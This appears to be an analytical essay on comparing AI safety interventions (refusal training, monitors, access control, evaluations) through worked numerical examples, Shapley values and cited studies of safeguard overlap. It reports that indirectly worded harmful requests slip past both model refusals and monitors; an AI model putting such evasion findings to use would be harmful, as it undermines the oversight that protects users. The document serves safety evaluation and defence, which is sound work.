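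In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object to the kind of argument that developers are trying to score. In their view, an aircraft is safe because engineers reduced its dangers throughout its design, not because it flew safely in tests. Many AI safety cases instead argue that a model is safe to release because its developer found nothing wrong at the end of development. Feakins and colleagues criticise the cyber template that Barrett and colleagues used, because it gives evidence for its claim about novel attacks but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. They also expect many quantitative methods to work poorly for advanced AI, and note that safety engineers already accept qualitative arguments.

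High confidence in an end-of-line test would not answer this objection, because the developer might have been able to remove the danger during training. But the method allows evidence from earlier stages, and Bloomfield and Rushby expect design and assurance to develop together. Feakins and colleagues instead recommend the British rule of reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable, under which a company may stop when the cost of a further measure is grossly disproportionate to the improvement. This rule also requires some quantification, because the company needs at least a rough estimate of how much the measure would reduce the risk.

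## A worked comparison of four AI interventions

The example below estimates how much harm an AI company would prevent by adding a training change, a monitor, an access control or an evaluation. Its figures are invented except those credited to a named study.

### Three safeguards on one pathway

Suppose people misuse a model in one way, such as getting its help with fraud, and the expected harm is 100 units a year. Three safeguards are available, and each multiplies the harm that reaches it by a fixed factor.

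| Safeguard | Multiplies harm by | Units averted alone | Units averted if added last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | 0.2 | 80 | 9.6 |
| Monitoring | 0.3 | 70 | 5.6 |
| Access control | 0.4 | 60 | 3.6 |
| Total | | 210 | 18.8 |

With all three in place, the remaining harm is 100 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 2.4 units, so together they avert 97.6. Neither total in the table is close to that. The total of 210 counts harm more than once when two or three safeguards would each have stopped it, while the total of 18.8 leaves that harm out.

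Doctors face the same problem when they ask what causes a disease. If someone who smokes, eats badly and never exercises has a heart attack, they may attribute it to each of these habits. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* notes that the shares of a disease attributed to separate risk factors can therefore add up to more than 100%.

The monitor's contribution depends on when the company adds it. It averts 70 units if it comes first, 28 after access control, 14 after training and 5.6 after both. All four figures are correct, but the team that built the monitor has an incentive to report the first because it is the largest.

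### Dividing the credit

We can get a single figure for each safeguard by averaging its contribution over every possible order (six orders for three safeguards). This average is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised to divide a group's gains among its members. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

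| Order of adding them | Training | Monitoring | Access control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, monitoring, access control | 80 | 14 | 3.6 |
| Training, access control, monitoring | 80 | 5.6 | 12 |
| Monitoring, training, access control | 24 | 70 | 3.6 |
| Monitoring, access control, training | 9.6 | 70 | 18 |
| Access control, training, monitoring | 32 | 5.6 | 60 |
| Access control, monitoring, training | 9.6 | 28 | 60 |
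| Average (Shapley value) | 39.2 | 32.2 | 26.2 |

Each row adds up to 97.6, so the averages do too. A quicker way to get the same averages in this example is to split each unit of averted harm equally among the safeguards that would have stopped it. Only training would stop 9.6 of the units. It shares 36.8 units with exactly one other safeguard and 33.6 with both others, so its value is 9.6 + 36.8/2 + 33.6/3 = 39.2.

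Shares like these are useful for describing what a set of safeguards has achieved or dividing its cost among departments. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, used the same kind of average for ten risk factors for stroke. Ten factors can be removed in more than 3.6 million orders, so they sampled 10,000. They estimated that removing all ten would prevent 88.6% of strokes, with high blood pressure accounting for 23.0 percentage points of that and physical inactivity for 19.5.

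But a measure's share of past success is a poor guide to what to buy next. Bhatt, Weiss and colleagues (2015), in *The effect of malaria control on Plasmodium falciparum in Africa*, estimated that malaria control had averted 663 million cases since 2000. They credited 68% of these to insecticide-treated bednets, 22% to drugs and 10% to indoor spraying. They warned that these shares mainly reflect how early and how widely each measure was introduced, and not necessarily how effective the measures are relative to one another. In a district where everyone already sleeps under a net, more nets may prevent very few cases.

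Similarly, if the company already has training and access control, adding a monitor will avert 5.6 more units, although the monitor's Shapley value is 32.2. The relevant figure is the marginal contribution given the measures the company already has. *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* likewise points to fractions calculated in sequence as the relevant ones when health measures are introduced one at a time.

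Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argues that people should choose what to do by Shapley value instead. In one of his examples, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. A large project needs both gifts and produces 15 units of good, while two smaller projects need one gift each and produce 10 units each. If both give to the large project, all 15 units depend on each person's gift, which looks better than 10. But together they produce only 15 units, when the two small projects would have produced 20. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each for the large project and 10 each for the small ones, which favours the better choice.

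The argument fails if Bob has already paid for his half of the large project. Alice can then add 15 units by completing it or 10 by funding a small one, so she should complete it, even though an equal split would give her credit for only 7.5. Defenders of the Shapley value reply that Bob's gift is no longer a decision, so it belongs in the baseline. Alice is then the only player, and her Shapley value equals her marginal contribution.

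That reply seems right, and it means that a single company has little use for the Shapley value. Safeguards already in place belong in the baseline, and a company choosing several at once can compare the totals for each combination directly. If it can fund only two, it would avert 94 units with training and monitoring, 92 with training and access control, and 88 with monitoring and access control.

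### When requests get past two safeguards together

These totals assume that the monitor stops 70% of the harm whether or not the model has been trained to refuse. But the requests that get past the model's refusal training may also get past the monitor, which would be a common-cause failure.

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested Google's Gemma 4 model and a set of safety monitors on 647 harmful requests, each written in three ways, from indirect to blunt. Gemma 4 answered 12 of the requests when the wording was blunt and 340 when it was indirect. The monitors also missed more of the indirect versions. When all the monitors were set to the same false-alarm rate, each was 1.1 to 6.4 times as likely to catch a request the model refused as one it answered. Both the model and the monitors seemed to treat blunt wording as a sign of harm.

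Suppose the monitor stops only 20% of the harm that gets past training. It can still stop 70 units on its own if it stops 66 of the 80 that training would stop and 4 of the 20 that training lets through. Testing the monitor alone would give the same 70% as before, so the test would not reveal its overlap with training. The company has already trained its model and is choosing what to add.

| Next purchase after training | Cost | Units averted if independent | Units averted with overlap | Per $1 million if independent | Per $1 million with overlap |
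|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | $1 million | 14 | 4 | 14 | 4 |
| Access control | $2 million | 12 | 12 | 6 | 6 |

The overlap puts access control ahead on both measures. Training and monitoring now avert 84 units together, which makes them the worst of the three pairs instead of the best. The Shapley values barely reflect the change. They become 36.2 for training, 29.2 for monitoring and 28.2 for access control, and still rank monitoring above access control because monitoring is added before training in half of the orders.

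Because of overlaps like this, Dung and Mai conclude that research should often favour a technique that fails in different circumstances from the others over one that fails less often.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured the overlap among safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before it carries them out. One safeguard was a list of fixed rules and the others were language models acting as judges. The rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions and one judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Two judges that each missed 10.5% missed 5.2% together, compared with the 1.1% expected under independence.

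Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

**equivalent layers = ln(share that gets past all layers) ÷ ln(geometric mean of the shares that get past each)**

In the invented example, 20% of the harm gets past training alone, 30% gets past the monitor alone and 16% gets past both. The geometric mean of the first two is √(0.2 × 0.3) = 0.245, so the pair counts as about 1.3 layers (ln 0.16 ÷ ln 0.245). Yang found 1.2 to 1.4 layers for pairs of judges and 1.9 to 2.1 for the rules with one judge, counting an action as missed if a judge referred it to a person. The overlap in the invented example is therefore about as large as the overlap between two real judges.

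A safeguard's accuracy on its own was a poor predictor of what it added to other safeguards. By the same count, some extra rules for cloud computing cut the share of dangerous actions that the rules missed from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they caught nothing that a set of three judges had missed. A crude blocklist that missed 86% of dangerous actions did catch a few that the judges had missed. Yang's tests did not include an attacker trying to get past all the safeguards at once, so the rules might overlap more with the judges in real use.

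### Adding an evaluation

An evaluation has no factor in the first table because it doesn't prevent harm directly. Its benefit depends on uncertainty about another safeguard. Suppose the company has installed both access control and training, which should leave 100 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 8 units of harm. But there is a 10% chance that training has failed without anyone noticing, perhaps because a later update undid it. Access control alone would then leave 100 × 0.4 = 40 units. The expected harm is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 40 = 11.2 units.

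A test would catch 80% of such failures, with no false alarms, and retraining would repair them completely.

| What the company does | Training works (90%) | Failure that the test can catch (8%) | Failure that the test misses (2%) | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 8 | 40 | 40 | 11.2 |
| Tests and repairs any failure it finds | 8 | 8 | 40 | 8.64 |
| Tests but does not act on the result | 8 | 40 | 40 | 11.2 |
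| Tests, repairs, and drops access control after a pass | 20 | 8 | 100 | 20.64 |

Used well, the test averts 2.56 units, which is its value of information. If nobody acts on the result, it averts nothing.

In the last row, the company is worse off than if it had never run the test. The pass was good evidence, since it lowered the chance of a failure from 10% to about 2%. Misplaced trust in a false pass accounts for only 1.2 of the 12 units of harm that the company adds by dropping access control. The other 10.8 come from cases in which training works, because access control was averting 12 units in those cases too. The company would save $2 million a year, so the decision could still be reasonable if it valued avoiding a unit of harm at less than about $167,000. But it would be accepting more harm to save money, and it should not describe the decision as a safety improvement.

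The evaluation and the monitor can now be compared on the same scale. With training and access control in place, a monitor would stop 20% of the remaining 8 units if training works. If training has failed, the monitor also receives the requests that the model should have refused, and would stop 70% of 40 units. Given a 90% chance that training works, the monitor averts an average of 0.9 × 1.6 + 0.1 × 28 = 4.24 units, compared with 2.56 for the evaluation. The evaluation is better value only if it costs less than about $600,000.

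The monitor and the evaluation also overlap, because both protect against a failure of training. Once the monitor is running, adding the evaluation averts only about 0.45 more units. A company that bought both based on their separate figures would expect to avert 6.8 units but would avert 4.7.

### Which inputs change the ranking

Every input so far is a guess, but some guesses matter much more than others. The table again covers the choice between monitoring and access control after training, with the overlap included. It changes one input at a time and shows the value at which monitoring overtakes access control.

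| Input | Value in the example | Monitoring averts more harm if it is | Monitoring averts more per dollar if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly harm without safeguards | 100 units | No value | No value |
| Share of harm that gets past training | 20% | No value | No value |
| Share of the remainder that monitoring stops | 20% | Above 60% | Above 30% |
| Share of the remainder that access control stops | 60% | Below 20% | Below 40% |
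| Cost of access control compared with monitoring | 2 times | No value | Above 3 times |
| Chance that training has silently failed | 0% | Above 44% | Above 4.8% |

The yearly harm has no effect on this ranking, just as the attack rate had none on the ranking of cockpit doors and air marshals. So the company would do better to spend its research budget measuring the share that the monitor stops after training. It can do this by testing the monitor only on requests that the trained model answers.

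Karne tested four monitors that read text on the indirect versions of his requests. They caught 4%, 26%, 47% and 55% of the requests that Gemma answered. If these percentages carried over to harm, access control would avert more harm than any of the four monitors. Per dollar, it would avert more than the two weaker monitors and less than the two stronger ones. The company may also be able to raise the share its monitor catches by retraining it. Karne retrained one monitor on harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings, and it then caught 89% of answered requests, up from 24%. If the monitor in the example also caught 89%, it would avert 17.8 units and beat access control both in total and per dollar. But Karne's retrained monitor also flagged 9% of harmless requests that contained words such as "kill", up from 0.4%.

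The last row of the table reveals an inconsistency in the example. The comparison of next purchases assumed that training would certainly work, while the evaluation example gave it a 10% chance of silent failure. If the company applies the 10% to both, monitoring averts 10.6 units of harm and access control averts 16.8. Access control still averts more in total, but monitoring averts more per dollar (10.6 units to 8.4). Monitoring looked like poor value because it largely duplicated the training, but that duplication is useful if the training might not be working.

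Changing one input at a time can also miss reversals in the ranking. Access control remains ahead per dollar if the monitor stops 25% of what gets past training or if there is a 3% chance of silent failure, but only if one of these is true. If both are, monitoring is ahead by about 7.0 to 6.7.

Some inputs are definitions rather than measurements. The judges in Yang's study could refer an action to a person instead of allowing or blocking it, and one judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on whether these referrals counted as catches or misses. In a real company, a referral would count as a catch only if someone reviewed it in time.

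The example covers a single pathway. If the monitor also averted more than 8 units of harm from a different kind of misuse, or from a misaligned model, it would avert more harm in total than access control. The example also treats all units of harm alike, but a regulator concerned mainly with disasters might choose the monitor if its 4 units came from making a disaster less likely.

The example also keeps the factors fixed, although people can change their behaviour in response to safeguards. Someone who gets a refusal can try softer wording, which could weaken both training and monitoring, and if people switched to another company's model, the benefit of all three safeguards would fall. Finally, the example ignores timing. If access control took six months to set up, it would avert 6 units in its first year instead of 12, and monitoring would avert more per dollar until the second year.
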